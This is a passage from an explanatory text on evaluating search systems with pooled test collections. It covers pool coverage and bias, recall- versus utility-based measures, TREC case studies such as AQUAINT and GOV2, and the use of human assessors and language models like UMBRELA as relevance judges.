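A TREC track may have 100 runs instead of 12. The effect of adding more systems was estimated by fitting a logarithmic curve to the average coverage of random subsets of 1 to 12 systems and extending it to 100. The projected coverage was 47.1%. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of systems adds the same amount, here about five percentage points. The curve fitted the 12 observed points to within 0.31 percentage points, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy at 100, which would depend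 largely on whether the other 88 systems resembled the first 12.

Part of the shortfall comes from the design, because twelve systems at depth 10 can supply at most 120 passages per query, and some D-MERIT queries have several hundred relevant passages. To test a deeper pool, the researchers pooled the same systems to depth 20 for 23 random queries. Of the 2,329 distinct passages in this pool, 311 were already on the D-MERIT list and human raters found 35 more that were relevant, for a total of 346. The list had 990 relevant passages for the same queries. Together, the pool and the list contained 1,025 known relevant passages, of which the pool covered 34% and the list 97%. Extrapolating to depth 100, the researchers estimated that the pool would contain 638 relevant passages and cover 60.8%, which is within the range attributed to Zobel.

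GPT-4's errors make these percentages less exact. In a sample of 650 passages that it had marked as relevant, a human rater disagreed with 141. If GPT-4 mislabeled the same proportion of the 990 passages, and none of the mislabeled ones were in the pool, the pool's coverage would rise from 34% to about 43%. Even then, the pool from 12 different systems would have missed more than half of the evidence. GPT-4 also rejected some relevant passages, and counting them would lower coverage.

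The separate list also let Rassin and colleagues test how well an incomplete gold standard ranks systems. They compared the true ranking with the rankings they got when each query had only one accepted passage. When they drew that passage at random from the full list, only 3.2% of the pairs of systems came out in the wrong order. When they used the first relevant passage in one system's results, so that the gaps depended on how that system ranked passages, 19.2% did.

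As they added more of the relevant passages, the rankings became more stable. For pairs of systems with a very significant difference in performance, about 20% of the passages were enough to reduce the error to about one pair in ten. Pairs without a significant difference required nearly all of them. This narrows Zobel's conclusion somewhat, because a pool with low coverage can still be used to identify a much better system, but should not be used to choose between two close ones.

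A recent medical collection shows how a team can find gaps in its own pool and how hard it is to know when none remain. Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, built mamaretrieval to test searches of guidelines for midwives. Its 3,185 queries and 63,650 short sections of text make about 203 million possible pairs. The first pool took the top ten sections for each query from each of three search systems. This gave 78,571 pairs, which a language model judged for relevance.

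Ren then checked 100 of the queries with a wider pool that took the top 20 sections from five systems. The first pool held only about 49% of the relevant sections found in the two rounds of judging. Scoring against the first pool had counted the other half as wrong answers. Ren enlarged the pool to the top 20 from six systems for every query, which nearly tripled the number of judged pairs to 230,964.

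On the same 100 queries, the wider five-system pool held about 99% of the known relevant sections, and Ren regards the released pool as close to saturated at the top of the rankings. But the wider pool was bound to score close to 100% because the list of known sections came from these same two rounds of judging. The first pool would also have scored close to 100% if Ren had measured it against itself. The first pool's 49% is more informative, though its true coverage was probably even lower, since any relevant section that both rounds missed would increase the total. To find out how much the wider pool missed, Ren would need a search that did not help build it, or an estimate such as capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between independent searches.

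### Measures that need the total and measures that do not

Missing documents affect some scores more than others. Lu and colleagues divide measures into recall-based and utility-based. Recall-based measures compare a system's list with the best possible result for the topic, so they require the total number of relevant documents or an ideal ranking of them. Utility-based measures estimate how much a user gets from the list itself. A system that finds the only two relevant documents in a collection can get a perfect recall-based score but a low utility-based score, because the rest of its list is useless to the user.

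Average precision (AP) is recall-based. It takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document in the system's list, adds these values, and divides by the total number of relevant documents, *R*. A relevant document the system missed adds nothing to the sum but still counts in *R*.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) is also recall-based. A relevant document at rank *i* adds its grade multiplied by a discount, usually 1 / log₂(1 + *i*), to the system's total, so documents lower down add less. The evaluator divides this total by the total for an ideal ranking, in which the highest-graded documents come first.

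Precision at *k* is utility-based and is simply the share of the top *k* documents that are relevant. Rank-biased precision (RBP) imagines a user who always reads the first document and moves from each one to the next with a fixed probability *p*. With *G*(*i*) equal to 1 if the document at rank *i* is relevant and 0 if it is not:

RBP = (1 − *p*) × sum of *G*(*i*) × *p*^(*i* − 1)

The modelled user reads five documents on average when *p* is 0.8 and 20 when *p* is 0.95. Neither precision at *k* nor RBP contains *R*.

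Suppose a system returns five documents, all judged, and those at ranks 1 and 3 are relevant. The pool contains four relevant documents. Later judging finds four more, none of them in this system's list:

| Measure | 4 known relevant documents | 8 known relevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 25% |
| AP | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| nDCG over 5 ranks | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Precision at 5 | 40% | 40% |
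| RBP with *p* = 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Recall and AP fall by half. nDCG falls less because the ideal ranking has only five places, and once five relevant documents fill them, finding more doesn't change it. This helps explain why Voorhees and colleagues emphasized nDCG over 10 ranks in the first round of TREC-COVID, along with precision at 5 and bpref, a measure that ignores unjudged documents. In 28 of the 30 topics, the assessors had already marked at least ten papers as fully relevant, so the ideal top ten could not improve.

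Lu and colleagues studied the 2009 and 2010 collections built on ClueWeb, a web crawl that NIST pooled to about depth 20. More than a quarter of the documents that entered the pools between depths 4 and 10 were relevant. Because the share of relevant documents fell so slowly with depth, they thought it likely that a fifth of the unjudged documents in the runs' top 50 were also relevant, which would double the number of known relevant documents.

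In the 2010 collection, the pools held about 35 relevant documents per topic, and an average run had 6.3 of them in its top 20. Its precision was therefore 32% and its pooled recall 18%. If the number of relevant documents doubled, recall would fall to 9%, but precision would stay at 32% because assessors had already judged all of the top 20.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether differences between systems held when they scored more of each list. They cut the 2010 pools to depth 10, noted which pairs of systems differed significantly when they scored ten documents per run, and then scored up to 1,000. Under AP, 77.5% of the original differences held. Under RBP, 97.8% held with *p* at 0.8, but only 79.6% with *p* at 0.95. They count this as evidence for utility-based measures, but the 79.6% figure suggests that concentrating on the top ranks matters at least as much as leaving out *R*. On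 a news collection pooled to depth 100, going from 100 to 1,000 documents changed almost nothing for either family of measures.

With RBP, evaluators can calculate how much unjudged documents could change a score. They score the list once with all of these counted as irrelevant and once with all of them counted as relevant, and the true score lies between the two. In the example above, if nobody had judged the document at rank 2, the score for those five ranks could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.49. With *p* at 0.95, the average range on the news collection was 0.317 to 0.319. On ClueWeb in 2010 it was 0.27 to 0.46, and Lu and colleagues called that uncertainty uncomfortably high. Such a range is much harder to calculate for recall-based measures, because a newly found relevant document can raise both the system's total and the total it is divided by.

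Removing unjudged documents from the lists before scoring, another possible remedy, made AP less stable on ClueWeb. With up to 400 documents scored, AP confirmed only 44.7% of the original differences and reversed the order in 15.8%. When the unjudged documents were left in, the figures were 78.4% and 1.8%. Lu and colleagues advise researchers who rely on recall-based measures to report utility-based ones as well, and not to score lists beyond the pool depth unless someone has shown that the collection allows it.

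Measures that leave out *R*, such as precision and RBP, still count a system's unjudged finds as wrong, as happened with system D earlier. Ren therefore recommends measuring whether the top results contain any relevant section and how high the first one ranks. These measures are more robust because one section judged relevant is enough, though a system still loses credit if its first relevant section is unjudged.

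*Against Recall*, a later essay by Zobel, Alistair Moffat and Laurence Park, called the use of recall to measure ranked querying "indefensible". The Noisy Channel's *in defense of recall* (2009) replied that they were at least half right, and agreed that recall is much harder to evaluate than precision. Precision at the top ranks may be all that matters to someone who reads the first few results and stops. But someone who needs every relevant item needs an estimate of *R*, even a poor one. The lawyers' searches in Blair and Maron's study had 79% precision, which didn't help them because recall was only 20%.

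### A warning sign in the judgments

NIST suspects that a pool is too shallow when more than a third of its judged documents are relevant, as they were for eight TREC-COVID topics. Relevant documents should become rare further down the rankings, so a pool in which they are still common probably ends too early.

Voorhees and colleagues treat a share of relevant documents above a third as strong evidence that a topic's judgments are unstable, but they don't treat a lower share as a guarantee that the judgments are stable. The first round of TREC-COVID was below a third overall, yet deeper judging still added many relevant papers. In D-MERIT's depth-20 pool, only 15% of the passages were relevant, yet the pool lacked two thirds of the known evidence.

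## Bias against systems that did not contribute to the pool

A gold standard that lacks half of the relevant documents can still rank systems correctly if the missing half resembles the half that the assessors found. Suppose a topic has 40 relevant documents, 20 that contain the words in the topic's title and 20 that do not. Systems E and F each find 20 of the 40. E searches for the title words and finds 16 documents that contain them and 4 that do not. F searches for related terms and finds 6 that contain the title words and 14 that do not. If the pool contains a random half of the relevant documents, each system can expect credit for about 10. If the pool contains only the 20 documents with title words, E gets credit for 16 and F for 6.

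Both pools have a coverage of 50%, but only the second is biased. In *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) call a collection biased if its known relevant documents are a non-random sample of all the relevant ones, so that it may rank some class of search methods unfairly. Systems that did not contribute to the pool are most at risk. A collection is reusable if it scores these systems fairly too.

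### The leave-out-uniques test

The builders of a new collection can't try it out on systems that don't exist yet. Zobel's solution was to treat each contributor in turn as if it were an outsider:

1. Score a contributing run with the full qrels.
2. Identify its unique finds, the accepted documents that no other run put into the pool.
3. Remove these from the qrels, so that they count as not relevant.
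4. Score the run again and note the percentage change.
5. Restore the qrels, repeat the procedure for every other run, and average the changes.

In the earlier example with three systems, the assessor accepted d1, d2, d5 and d7. Only B had returned d5, and only C had returned d7. Without d5 in the pool, B's precision falls from 75% to 50%, a drop of a third. Without d7, C's falls from 50% to 25%, a drop of a half. A stays at 50%, because other systems also found both of its relevant documents. The average drop across the three systems is 28%, so this pool would be a poor basis for judging a fourth system.

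Zobel left out one run at a time, but later versions of the test leave out all of a group's runs together, because they are often variants of the same system. If the group behind B had submitted a second run that also returned d5, d5 would stay in the pool when either run was left out alone, and the test would show no drop in score. A group that did not contribute has no runs in the pool, so d5 would be missing from the qrels.

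The organizers of NeuCLIR ran both versions of the test on their 2023 collections (*Overview of the TREC 2023 NeuCLIR Track*, 2024). Leaving out whole teams changed the scores more than leaving out single runs. Scores for the top 20 documents remained fairly stable at the top of the rankings, but recall over 1,000 documents did not. With only five teams in the main task, the organizers had added 71 baseline runs of their own to the pools. When they removed these runs, both versions gave less stable results in almost every task.

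Buckley and colleagues list the average differences for several TREC collections:

| Collection | Left out together | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-3 ad hoc | One run | 2.2% |
| TREC-5 ad hoc | One run | 0.5% |
| TREC-8 ad hoc | One group | 0.8% |
| TREC-9 web | One group | 1.1% |
| TREC-8 cross-language | One group | 6.3% |
| TREC 2001 cross-language | One group | 8.0% |

The first two figures come from Zobel, who used a slightly different version of average precision, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest. Replacing the assessors or choosing other topics can change scores by amounts as large as the first four figures. NIST therefore treated differences of this size as noise and considered the collections reusable. Buckley and colleagues advise caution with the two cross-language collections when a system returns many unjudged documents near the top of its list.

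The 2001 cross-language track searched Arabic documents, and its pools depended heavily on individual teams. Fredric Gey and Douglas Oard report in TREC's *Proceedings* (2001) that, on average, 40% of the relevant documents a team found were found by no other team. Three new teams joined in 2002, and according to TREC's summary of that year's track, no run uniquely contributed more than 6% of the known relevant documents in the same collection. The two percentages have different denominators, but Gey and Oard considered the first unusually high and the second typical.

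The test cannot detect bias when all the contributors are alike. If every group had submitted system A's list, there would be no unique finds and every score would stay the same, however biased the pool was against a system that did not contribute. Voorhees and colleagues note that any problem such a test finds is real, but that it can miss others because it can use only the runs available when the collection was built. The average can also hide a large drop for a single run, as happened in 2005.

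### One unusual run in the AQUAINT collection

Two TREC tracks of 2005, HARD and robust retrieval, used the same 50 topics and the same collection, AQUAINT, which held 1,033,461 newswire stories. NIST had chosen the topics because earlier systems had done poorly on them. The topics already had judgments for an older collection, Disks4&5, which held about 528,000 documents, mostly news.

NIST pooled 50 runs to depth 55 and expected a good result. The usual depth was 100, but simulated pools of depth 50 on older collections had been nearly as reliable as the full ones. The runs were also more varied than usual. Some involved people interacting with the system, others used the old judgments, and together the runs covered many retrieval models.

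One of the runs, sab05ror1, came from Chris Buckley's company, Sabir Research. The system built each query from the 250 terms that occurred most often in the topic's relevant documents from Disks4&5, then adjusted their weights to perform as well as possible on that collection. The queries' mean average precision (MAP), which is AP averaged over the topics, was 0.90 on Disks4&5 but only 0.266 on AQUAINT, slightly above the median of the pooled runs.

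Sab05ror1 put 2,750 documents into the pool, 55 for each of 50 topics. About 405 of them, or 15%, were relevant documents that no other run had contributed. This was the highest proportion for any run in TREC's main ad hoc collections. Earlier runs with many unique finds had usually been among the best of their year, and people had removed irrelevant documents from the top of those runs' lists. Sab05ror1 was an average run, and nobody had looked at any AQUAINT documents to produce it.

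Without the relevant documents that only it found, sab05ror1 would have scored 0.202 instead of 0.266, a loss of nearly a quarter. The next largest drop was 12%, for a University of Maryland run that was the best in the pool and had involved extensive human judging. No other run lost more than 8%, and the average for the collection was 3.2%. If Sabir Research had not taken part that year, the average drop would have been even smaller, and a later user of the same method would have received an unfairly low score without knowing it.

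### Measuring the bias with titlestat

The unique finds were spread over most of the topics, so a few odd topics could not explain them. Buckley and colleagues compared the relevant documents in the two collections and noticed that those in AQUAINT contained the words of the topic titles more often. They defined a measure of this, titlestat. For a set of *N* documents and a title word *t*, let *n*(*t*) be the number of documents in the set that contain the word and *df*(*t*) the number that contain it in the whole collection. Then, for one topic:

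titlestat = average over the title words of *n*(*t*) / min(*N*, *df*(*t*))

The final figure is the average over all topics. It is 1 if every document contains every title word and 0 if no document contains any. The minimum in the denominator allows for words too rare to appear in every document of the set. Suppose a topic has 100 relevant documents and a title of two words. The first word is common and occurs in 70 of them, which gives 0.7. The second occurs in only 40 documents in the whole collection, 20 of them relevant, which gives 20/40 = 0.5. The titlestat for this topic is the average of the two, 0.6.

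Titlestat was 0.588 for the relevant documents in Disks4&5 and 0.719 for those in AQUAINT. It was higher for AQUAINT in 48 of the 50 topics, far too many to be chance. AQUAINT also has only newswire stories, from a later period, and different assessors judged it, but Buckley and colleagues thought these differences unlikely to matter. The older documents were longer, which should have given them more title words. Buckley's team concluded that the AQUAINT pool had missed many relevant documents with few title words.

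Sab05ror1 provides more direct evidence. The documents it retrieved had a titlestat of 0.388, compared with an average of 0.600 for the other runs. The relevant documents that only this run contributed to the pool had a titlestat of 0.530, well below the 0.719 for all known relevant documents. So the other 49 runs had missed some relevant documents with fewer title words, though one run isn't enough to tell how many more there were.

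### How a larger collection fills the pool

Most search systems give extra weight to the words in a topic's title because those words describe what the searcher wants, so documents containing them rank first. Suppose a system ranks every document with all the title words above every other document. If the collection has 60 such documents, a pool of depth 100 takes all of them and the next 40. If a larger collection has 600, the same depth takes only documents with all the title words, and assessors never see the relevant documents missing one or more of those words.

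Buckley and colleagues checked this by calculating titlestat separately for each rank. In both collections it began high, fell quickly and then declined slowly. In AQUAINT, which has twice as many documents, it stayed high to a deeper rank, and the probability that a document was relevant also fell more slowly. Both figures were still high at rank 55, where the AQUAINT pool ended, so many relevant documents with fewer title words probably lay below the cutoff. In Disks4&5, the steep fall in both figures was over by that rank. In *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, a talk on the history of retrieval evaluation, Voorhees says that the early TREC pools were deep enough to get past this "swell" of documents with title words, but that a pool of fixed depth stays within it as collections grow.

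Titlestat increased regardless of whether a topic had few known relevant documents or hundreds. A safe pool depth therefore depends on the size of the collection, and the earlier simulations at depth 50 were misleading because they used smaller collections.

### GOV2 and the proposed remedies

The Terabyte track used a much larger collection, GOV2, with about 25 million web pages. In 2004 the leave-out-uniques test gave an average difference of 9.6% and a maximum of 45.5%, though overall performance was so low that small changes in score produced large percentage differences. In 2005 the average was 3.9% and the maximum 17.7%, and pooling seemed to work well.

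Buckley and colleagues doubted that a deeper pool would help. On GOV2, titlestat, which measures how often a topic's title words occur in a set of documents, was still about 0.8 at rank 100 and 0.68 at rank 1,000, so even a pool ten times as deep would have consisted largely of documents with title words. Among the known relevant documents, titlestat was 0.889 in 2004 and 0.898 in 2005. The Terabyte track required groups to submit a run based on the title alone, and most runs were of this kind. They shared the pool's bias, so leaving one group's runs out of the pool changed little. Assessors judged 18% of the pooled documents relevant in 2004 and 23% in 2005, compared with about 5% for the TREC-8 ad hoc collection. Both GOV2 figures are well under the one-third warning level that NIST applied to TREC-COVID.

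A high titlestat alone does not prove bias. A smaller TREC-8 collection of 250,000 web pages had a titlestat of 0.850, compared with 0.688 for the news collection with the same topics. To check whether the web pool had missed many relevant documents, the researchers built a run in the same way as sab05ror1 and had an assessor judge its first 15 unjudged documents for each topic. The assessor found less than one new relevant document per topic. The researchers did not report such a search on GOV2 and describe the evidence of bias there as circumstantial.

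They proposed four kinds of remedy, each with a drawback:

- **Narrower topics.** With fewer documents to find, systems would get past the title words sooner. But results on such topics might not apply to ordinary searches, and AQUAINT was biased even on topics with few relevant documents.
- **Reading deeper for the same cost.** Move-to-front pooling gives priority to runs that have just supplied a relevant document. With the number of judgments needed for a depth-50 pool, it would have recovered 79% of the relevant documents in the official pool. It could extend a depth-100 pool to about depth 200, which is still far too shallow for GOV2. Sampling documents from different ranks could go deeper, but nobody knew how best to divide up the ranks.
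- **More varied runs.** Organizers could require manual searches or runs like sab05ror1. AQUAINT's runs were varied and its pool was still biased, although the variety did reveal the problem.
- **A fair subset of the judgments.** Researchers could discard judgments until the rest were unbiased and then score systems with bpref, which ignores unjudged documents. Nobody knew how to construct such a subset.

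Later experience with methods that choose the next document to judge has been mixed. TREC's 2017 Common Core track used a bandit method, which keeps drawing documents from the runs that have already supplied relevant ones. Voorhees reports that the collection was less reusable than hoped because it had too few judgments. In a simulation with about 300 judgments per topic, the method could be unfair even to runs that contributed. For one topic with 324 known relevant documents, a single run had 98 of them in its top 100 and supplied a third of the relevant documents that the method found. When runs were scored by precision at 10, one run fell 11 places with the bandit method, whereas no run fell more than one place with random sampling from different ranks. For MAP, however, the largest fall was seven places with sampling and two with the bandit method.

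Buckley and colleagues considered a biased collection still usable for some purposes. Comparisons between systems that contributed to the pool should be unaffected. Missing judgments can only lower the score of a system that did not contribute, so if a new method beats the published TREC results, the improvement is real. But a better method, such as their example of a system that looks for concepts instead of particular words, may appear to be no better.

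### Old pools and neural retrieval

Nearly all the older pools predate neural retrieval models, which learn from examples how queries relate to documents and can match texts that share few words. Whether those pools are fair to neural systems became a practical question once these systems started to outperform word matching.

Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, using runs from the 2019 deep learning track, which had pooled traditional and neural systems to depth 10 on 43 queries. They randomly chose half of the traditional runs, built a pool from them alone and used it to score the remaining runs, keeping all of a group's runs on the same side of the split. They did the same with half of the neural runs, and repeated each procedure ten times. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between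 the ranking of the neural runs outside the pool under these smaller pools and their ranking under the full judgments. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result.

| Task and measure | Pool of traditional runs | Pool of neural runs |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, nDCG over 10 ranks | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Documents, MRR | −0.12 | 0.64 |
| Passages, nDCG over 10 ranks | 0.57 | 0.87 |
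| Passages, MRR | 0.00 | 0.81 |

Ranking the neural systems by MRR using the traditional pools was no better than chance. These pools also tended to underestimate the neural systems' scores, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that a neural system was worse than a traditional one.

The comparison is uneven, though, because each task had 11 traditional runs and 26 or 27 neural ones. Half of the traditional runs is five or six, while half of the neural runs is about 13. The neural pools also ranked traditional passage runs from outside the pool better than the traditional pools did, with a tau of 0.89 by nDCG against 0.79. If each pool simply favored its own kind of system, the result would have been the reverse. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that the number and variety of runs may explain part of their results.

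Voorhees and colleagues tested a much better pool, TREC-8's, which NIST had built from 71 runs at depth 100. They produced five new runs: two based on BM25 and three from neural models of different designs. Pooling these to depth 50 with 52 old TREC-8 submissions that had not contributed to the original pool yielded 3,842 unjudged documents. The original assessors were no longer available, so new ones read the old judgments to see how their predecessors had interpreted each topic, then judged the additional documents.

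Only 158 (4%) of the 3,842 documents were relevant, and 18 of the 50 topics gained none. No run had more than 23 of the new relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues then ranked all 134 runs, old and new, with the original qrels and with the enlarged ones. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.993 for MAP and 0.999 for precision at 10.

System rankings on single topics were less stable. On one topic, the neural model monoBERT rose 53 places when four new relevant documents were added to the 28 already known. Its average precision was still very poor, having risen from 0.002 to 0.019. Most automatic systems had done badly on that topic, so tiny differences in score decided their order.

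The same experiment shows why a large number of unjudged documents is a weak sign of unfairness. One of the neural models, TCT-ColBERT, returned more unjudged documents than any TREC-8 submission, but few of them were relevant. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) therefore counts both the unjudged documents a new system returns and the relevant documents among them. The second count is the one that bears on fairness, but unlike the first, it requires more judging.

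The three neural runs were not especially good. The researchers had trained the models on other data and had not adapted them to news, and two of the three scored below plain BM25. A stronger neural system might find more unknown relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues concede this but think a serious error is unlikely, because such a system would have to find many new relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones, on enough topics to change its average score. They limit their conclusion to TREC-8 and collections built in a similar way.

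Of the 4,728 relevant documents in that pool, 1,131 came only from manual runs. Voorhees and colleagues removed these and checked how many the new neural runs and the previously unpooled automatic runs could restore. These runs found fewer than 100, of which TCT-ColBERT found 50. The neural models found some documents that older automatic systems had missed, but far fewer than the manual searchers had found. Losing about a fifth of the relevant documents still left the ranking of the runs nearly unchanged, with a tau of 0.98 for MAP, because the manual runs were so far ahead that they stayed at the top of the ranking without their unique finds, and the automatic runs had seldom retrieved the lost documents.

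The two studies are compatible, because half a dozen runs at depth 10 make a far weaker pool than 71 runs at depth 100. A collection may not be reusable even when neural systems contributed to its pool. In 2021 the deep learning track moved to a collection 3.7 times as large. Assessors judged depth-10 pools, and a program that learned from their decisions then selected more documents for them to judge. In 40 of the 57 topics, more than half of the judged documents were relevant. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022), in *Too many Relevants*, concluded that the judging budget had run out before assessors could find an adequate sample of the relevant documents. The collection was not reusable, and measures based on recall were unreliable even for the systems that had contributed. Precision at the top ranks did little to separate the systems, because many easily reached the maximum. The usual tests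 of a collection's quality failed too, because they rely on the systems' scores.

A popular collection may also develop the opposite bias as it ages and give new systems too much credit, because researchers choose designs that score well on it and train new models to imitate earlier winners. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had new assessors rejudge documents from the 2019 deep learning collection, then scored those assessors as if they were search systems. This gave an estimated realistic upper limit of about 0.81 for nDCG over 10 ranks, and the best models had already reached 0.78 to 0.80. Parry and colleagues suspect that any higher score would reflect the original assessors' opinions rather than better searching. Some models also fell considerably in the rankings under the new judgments.

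### Adding each new system's documents to the pool

A more direct remedy is to keep adding to the pool. When a new system arrives, an assessor judges the documents it retrieved that have no judgments yet and adds the results to the qrels. All earlier judgments remain in use. NIST can rarely afford the human assessors for this, but language models have made judging cheap enough for a company to do it routinely. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena et al., 2026) describes the method's use at JPMorganChase.

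They first tested it on four public benchmarks with 11 systems. Ten of the systems came from five neural models, each used once alone and once combined with BM25, and the eleventh was BM25 alone. For every query, they pooled the top 100 documents from each system, and GPT-4.1 judged them. Because the lists overlapped, this took about 650,000 judgments instead of 1.9 million.

To measure the bias of a closed pool, Nelson and colleagues left out one family of systems at a time. A family was one of the five models, with both of its systems, or BM25. They counted the family's unique contributions as not relevant and checked which pairs of systems changed order:

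| Benchmark | Pairs in the wrong order | Largest loss in nDCG over 10 ranks |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (finance questions) | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | 0 | 0.008 |

Judging the left-out family's documents removed all 19 errors. This was bound to happen because Nelson and colleagues had treated the full pool's ranking as correct. The experiment shows how much a closed pool can disadvantage a new system, but it can't reveal relevant documents that all 11 systems missed.

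Relevant documents that a new system adds to the pool can also lower the recall-based scores of earlier systems. The scores fall more on some queries than on others, which can change how those systems rank on average. Nelson and colleagues tested how often this happens by adding the systems in 500 random orders per benchmark and looking for reversals in nDCG. They found none on TREC-COVID or Natural Questions. On FiQA, 54% of the orders produced at least one reversal, but nearly all the reversals involved two systems whose final scores differed by 0.000014. No pair more than 0.001 apart changed places.

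The bank then used the method to choose a search system for financial news. Over four weeks the comparison grew from five configurations to 62, many of them variants of the same few models. The final pool had 766,350 judgments, about a fifth of what separate evaluations would have needed, and cost roughly $800.

An open pool requires a judge who applies the same standard years later, whether or not that standard is sound. For TREC-8, NIST had to find new assessors. Nelson and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 and recommend rejudging a sample of the old documents if the provider withdraws that version.

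## Human assessors and language models as judges

Every measure described so far treats the assessor's decisions as correct. But a relevance judgment records only that one person, on one occasion, accepted a document as an answer to a topic. Someone else might decide differently, and so might the same person at another time. For topics that NIST develops itself, the assessor is usually the person who wrote the topic and so knows best what it should cover. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, describes the judgment as a prediction that the assessor would include the document in a report on the topic, although nobody writes that report.

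When a topic comes from a search engine's logs, nobody can ask the person who typed it what they meant, so disagreements over its meaning can't be settled. One query in TREC's 2024 retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track was about why cancer rates are higher "on the east coast". The NIST assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Ashkenazi Jewish, or Eastern European, heritage. Upadhyay and colleagues, who analyzed the track's judgments, took the query to mean the east coast of the United States and disagreed with the assessor.

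### When assessors disagree

Researchers can measure how far two assessors agree on a topic by the overlap between the documents they accepted:

overlap = documents that both accepted / documents that at least one accepted

Suppose two assessors read the same pool of ten documents. The first accepts d1 to d6, and the second accepts d1 to d4, d7 and d8. Both accepted four of the documents and at least one of them accepted eight, so the overlap is 4/8, or 50%. Four systems had supplied the pool with five documents each:

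| System | Documents returned | Precision, first assessor | Precision, second assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | d1, d2, d3, d4, d5 | 100% | 80% |
| X | d1, d2, d3, d5, d9 | 80% | 60% |
| Y | d1, d5, d6, d9, d10 | 60% | 20% |
| Z | d5, d6, d7, d8, d9 | 40% | 40% |

Three of the four scores depend on the assessor, but the ranking changes less. The four systems form six pairs, and only Y and Z change order between assessors, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

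Averaging over many topics usually makes the system rankings based on different assessors' judgments more similar. An assessor may like the documents that system Z finds for one topic, but another assessor with different preferences judges the next. The effects of these preferences largely cancel out unless they consistently favor the same systems.

Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested whether system rankings depend on who judges the documents, in a study published in 1998 and, in a journal version, in 2000. She had three independent sets of judgments for each of 48 topics from TREC-4. Choosing one assessor's judgments for each topic gives 3^48, or about 8 × 10^22, possible answer keys. An answer key can also combine the assessors' judgments, accepting every document that any of them accepted or only those that all of them did. Voorhees ranked the TREC-4 runs by mean average precision under different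 answer keys and compared the rankings. She reported that they correlated highly. The same held for other topics, measures and groups of assessors, and when a group's judgments replaced those of a single person.

Relevance judgments can therefore differ between assessors and still show which of two systems is better, but a system's score means little by itself. Voorhees warns that comparing scores from two different TREC collections is invalid, and that scores change with the assessor. Recall, for example, is divided by the number of documents that one assessor accepted. System W found five of the first assessor's six documents but only four of the second's. Even people can't reach the theoretical maximum. If the second assessor in the example were a search system scored against the first assessor's judgments, the second assessor's precision and recall would both be 67%.

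Comparisons between systems are less reliable if different people judge different systems' documents. In the RAGTIME track, an assessor for each language judges a topic's documents in that language, and Soboroff and Awad acknowledge that these assessors can't match each other's thinking exactly. If the Chinese assessor is stricter than the Russian one, a system that returns more Chinese documents will score lower than an equally good one that returns more Russian documents.

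There is also a limit to how arbitrary the judgments can be. In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues, surprised by Voorhees's result, labeled random documents from the pools as relevant and ranked the TREC systems again. The best systems now looked like the worst. Two years later, Javed Aslam and Robert Savell explained that random labels reward systems for returning the same documents as other systems, while the best systems succeed by finding documents that others miss. Judgments that favor popular documents therefore harm the best systems most, and a ranking is safe from a judge's errors only if those errors don't depend on which system found the document.

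### UMBRELA at TREC 2024

Judging a typical TREC track takes about six contractors two to four weeks, according to Soboroff. Bing has used language models alongside human judges since late 2022, and its researchers found the models' judgments about as accurate as people's for evaluating systems. UMBRELA is an open-source version of Bing's method.

For each query and passage, UMBRELA prompts GPT-4o to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches it and how trustworthy the passage is. The model returns a grade: 0 for an unrelated passage, 1 for a related passage that contains no part of an answer, 2 for a partial or complete answer that may be unclear or buried in other material, and 3 for a passage devoted to the query that contains an answer. The prompt includes no examples of judged passages.

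The 2024 RAG track compared UMBRELA with NIST's ordinary process while the evaluation was under way. Assessors chose topics that interested them, and each topic judged by people went through one of the first three processes in this table:

| Process | Topics | Average pool | Passages shown to the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 27 | 332 | 332 |
| Filtering: UMBRELA removes passages graded 0 | 29 | 305 | 188 |
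| Post-editing: the same, but assessors see UMBRELA's grades and can change them | 30 | 332 | 195 |
| UMBRELA alone | 301 | 360 | None |

Upadhyay and colleagues then ranked the runs by UMBRELA's judgments and by the assessors' judgments for the same topics. The next table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings, first for scores averaged over all the topics and then, in brackets, as the average of the correlations for single topics:

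| UMBRELA compared with | nDCG over 20 ranks | nDCG over 100 ranks | Recall over 100 ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual judging | 0.890 (0.553) | 0.944 (0.767) | 0.929 (0.829) |
| Filtering | 0.885 (0.616) | 0.922 (0.783) | 0.931 (0.873) |
| Post-editing | 0.867 (0.718) | 0.943 (0.829) | 0.919 (0.880) |

The track's 77 runs form 2,926 pairs. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.890 means that UMBRELA and the assessors ordered about 160 of them, or 5.5%, differently. On a typical single topic, with a tau of 0.553, they disagreed about 22%. Averaging over topics removed much of the disagreement, as it had in Voorhees's study, but agreement was lower with fewer topics. In random samples of nine of the 27 fully manual topics, tau for the first measure averaged 0.768, compared with 0.890 for all 27.

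They concluded that UMBRELA can replace manual judging for ranking runs in evaluations like TREC's. Otero and Parapar (2026) add in *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* that many consider a correlation of 0.89 close to the limit set by disagreement among human assessors. The TREC experiment can't confirm this, because NIST lacked the time and money to have a second person judge the same topics. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the 0.553 on single topics reflects the model's errors or the usual differences between two assessors.

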